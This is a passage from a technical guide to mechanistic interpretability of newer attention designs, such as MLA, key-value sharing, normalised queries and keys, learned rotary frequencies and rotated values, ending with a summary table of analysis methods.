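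Intervening on $W_{UK}^h c_j$ changes one head's attention, while intervening on $c_j$ changes the attention and outputs of all 128 heads. In merged code, the per-head keys don't exist as activations, so an analyst can't patch them. Head outputs and attention weights are the safest places to intervene on a single head.

### Whether the two parts are content and position

*Grouped Value Attention* (2026), which proposes a related design, calls the unrotated part of the score "content" and the rotary part "position". These labels describe how the model processes the two parts, but neither part necessarily does only what its label suggests.

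The rotary key $W_{KR}\, x_j$ depends on the token, so the rotary part can give one token a higher score than another at the same distance. It can also match content over moderate distances because, with a base of 10,000 and 64 dimensions, its slowest plane turns by only about 0.13 radians over 1,000 tokens, even before any rescaling for long texts. The unrotated part can also depend on position, through positional information from earlier layers.

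If the rotary part of the score were purely positional, its four-term split would contain only the term for the average query and average key. To test this for one head, an analyst can replace every token's rotary key with the average key before applying the rotation, then recompute that head's attention. If the pattern hardly changes, the rotary part is positional for that head. The rotary part may still match content in another head of the same layer, because each head has its own rotary query.

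Recomputing attention from each part alone is a useful second test, but it can miss heads that depend on both. Suppose three tokens have unrotated scores of 3, 3 and 0 and rotary scores of 0, 2 and 2. The sums are 3, 5 and 2, so the second token gets 84% of the attention. With either part alone, two tokens tie for the most attention, and each gets less than half.

*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes MLA as adding two sets of attention weights. MLA actually adds two sets of scores before the softmax, which multiplies their effects, so a token that scores high on both can receive much more attention than other tokens. The review also suggests that the separate rotary key explains why MLA outperforms MHA in DeepSeek's tests, but notes that no one had reported an ablation of that key.

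### Keys that double as values

In Gemma 4's global layers, except in the two smallest models, the values are the keys before rotation. Apart from normalisation, a head's OV matrix is then $W_O^h W_K$, and its QK matrix contains the same $W_K$. A head can therefore use anything it can copy from a token to find that token. This makes the weights easier to interpret, since the same set of directions is used for matching and copying, but it also means that which tokens a head attends to is no longer cleanly separated from what it copies.

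Storing a key and a value of 512 numbers each takes 1,024 numbers. Only 128 of the key's numbers rotate, and the rest can be recovered from the value, so a compact cache can store just the value and those 128. That makes 640 numbers, or 37.5% fewer. As *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* shows, ordinary software still stores both vectors in full. Editing a cached key in that software leaves the value unchanged, but editing the stored vector in a compact cache would change both.

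DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp kept MLA but added an indexer, a small component that selects which tokens the heads can attend to (*Leyline*, 2026). A token with zero attention may therefore have been excluded before any head scored it. DeepSeek-V4 dropped MLA. All heads in a layer now share one vector per cache entry, which serves as both key and value, and each entry combines several tokens (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

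Compressed entries make attention patterns harder to interpret. The model builds each one as a weighted average of token vectors, with different weights in every dimension, so we can't convert the attention on an entry into one number per token. Recent tokens also have uncompressed entries, so an analyst can still look for previous-token heads. Each head has a learned sink score that adds to the softmax denominator, so it can attend to almost nothing without needing the first token as a sink.

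In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), layers also share these long-range entries. The decoder half of the model builds its entries from the output of the encoder half. Patching one entry can therefore change heads in several layers directly, so a list of affected heads has to cover every layer that uses that entry.

### Normalised queries and keys

Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4 normalise each query and key before computing the score, and so does Qwen3 according to its published code. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each dimension by a learned gain. With the gains in diagonal matrices $G_Q$ and $G_K$, and the usual division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, the score is

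$$s_{ij} = \sqrt{d_h}\;\frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top G_Q R_{-\Delta} G_K W_K\, x_j}{\lVert W_Q x_i \rVert\, \lVert W_K x_j \rVert}$$

When queries and keys are normalised, the numerator of the attention score is still a product of residual vectors and a matrix, but the denominator also depends on both tokens. Dividing by the query's length scales all of that query's scores equally, which makes attention sharper or flatter without changing the order of the tokens. Dividing by the key's length can change the order. With a query of (1, 0) and keys of (3, 4) and (2, 0), the plain dot products are 3 and 2, so the first key scores higher. After normalisation with gains of 1, the keys become proportional to (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), and the second scores higher. A table of token-pair scores computed from the QK matrix alone would therefore rank the wrong token first.

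In the first layer, we can correct for this by dividing each entry of the table by the two lengths, which depend only on the tokens. In later layers, we can record the lengths on a real text and hold them fixed, and the score then splits exactly into contributions from earlier components. This split explains the score the model computed on that text, but it doesn't predict what happens if we remove a component, because the removal also changes the lengths.

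Normalisation makes some of the analysis easier. If all gains are 1, no score can exceed $\sqrt{d_h}$, about 11.3 for a head size of 128. Cosine similarity between whole keys also becomes meaningful if we measure it before the gain, because with normalisation, rescaling a single plane's weights changes the scores.

Some models normalise values too. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* describes a version in which the software normalises each value, without a learned gain, before storing it. The OV matrix then gives the direction of what a head writes but not its size.

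### Learned frequencies

In LeRoPE, the model of Karypis and colleagues, training adjusts the frequency of each plane. Each plane has the same learned frequency in every layer and head of a model, but that frequency can no longer be computed from the base, so analysis code has to load the learned values.

Training pushed the slowest planes close to zero, much as p-RoPE does by design. It also produced the slow, dominant positional plane mentioned earlier. An analyst who assumes that slow planes match content would misread this plane, but plotting its contribution against distance shows that it lowers the scores of distant tokens.

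*AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and learns frequencies for each head separately, or for each group in GQA. Heads in a group have to share frequencies if they share rotated keys. Rotating a query at position $i$ by $i\theta$ and a key at position $j$ by $j\theta'$ changes the angle between them by $i\theta - j\theta'$, which depends on the distance $i - j$ alone only if $\theta = \theta'$.

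With AdaRoPE, plane 20 can rotate quickly in one group and slowly in another. Averaging vector lengths by plane index across heads would mix unrelated frequencies, so plots should use frequency on the horizontal axis. Each query head also has its own scaling factor, which can grow with the length of the text. The factor doesn't change which token scores highest, but raw scores can be compared between heads or text lengths only if they include it.

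Wang and colleagues argue that heads need different frequencies because they attend over different ranges. They measured the effective number of tokens a head attends to as one divided by the sum of its squared attention weights. In Llama 3 8B, this number stayed between 1 and 2 at every text length for head 17 of layer 29, while for head 13 of layer 0 it grew with the text and reached a few hundred. They also trained one-head models to detect whether a token lay within a certain window, and with wider windows the models used planes that rotate more slowly.

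This is good evidence that heads use frequencies differently, but it doesn't show that each head needs its own set. Karypis and colleagues tried separate frequencies for each layer and head and found that sharing one set worked best. Both groups trained models of at most about 2.7 billion parameters, and Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer use fixed bases. Learned frequencies therefore seem to matter mainly for research models so far.

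### Rotated values

García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026), in *RoVE*, rotate the values as well as the queries and keys, and then undo the rotation for the query's position. This gives the head a different OV matrix at each distance:

$$W_{OV}(\Delta) = W_O R_{-\Delta} W_V$$

In a plane that turns by 1 radian per token, a token at distance 3 contributes almost the opposite of what it would contribute at distance 0. A head can therefore promote a word at one distance and suppress it at another. Methods such as MAPS, which search the OV matrix for relations like country to capital, would have to repeat the search at several distances. Results should be stable across distances for relations that lie in planes that turn slowly.

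García-Castellanos and colleagues tested the design only in models of 124 and 354 million parameters. In the larger one, perplexity at the training length fell from 15.64 to 15.52. But they point out that DeepSeek-V4 uses the same operation. Its cache entries serve as both keys and values and have 64 rotated dimensions, so the model reverses the rotation in each head's output. In those dimensions, what a token contributes to the output depends on its distance from the current token.

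### Summary of the designs

| Design | Effect on the QK matrix | Effect on the unit | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial rotary encoding, including p-RoPE | Fixed part plus distance-dependent part | None | Check which dimensions rotate and read the parts separately |
| Alternating rotary and NoPE layers | Fixed in NoPE layers | None | Analyse the two kinds of layer separately; rearrange words as well as vectors |
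| MLA | Fixed part plus distance-dependent part, before normalisation | All heads share a compressed vector and a rotary key | Intervene on attention weights or head outputs; test whether the rotary part depends on the token |
| Keys reused as values | Shares a factor with the OV matrix | One set of weights provides keys and values | State whether an edit changes the key, the value or both |
| Entries that combine tokens (DeepSeek-V4) | Applies to entries instead of single tokens | All heads, and in V4.1-Flash several layers, share entries | Report attention by entry; check every layer that uses it |
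| Normalised queries and keys | Score also depends on vector lengths | None | Include the gains and divide by the measured lengths |
| LeRoPE | Learned frequencies, the same in all heads | None | Load the frequencies; plot contributions against distance |
| AdaRoPE | Learned frequencies for each head or group | Frequencies belong to the group, scaling to the query head | Compare planes by frequency, and include the scaling |
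| RoVE | None | None | Compute the OV matrix at several distances |
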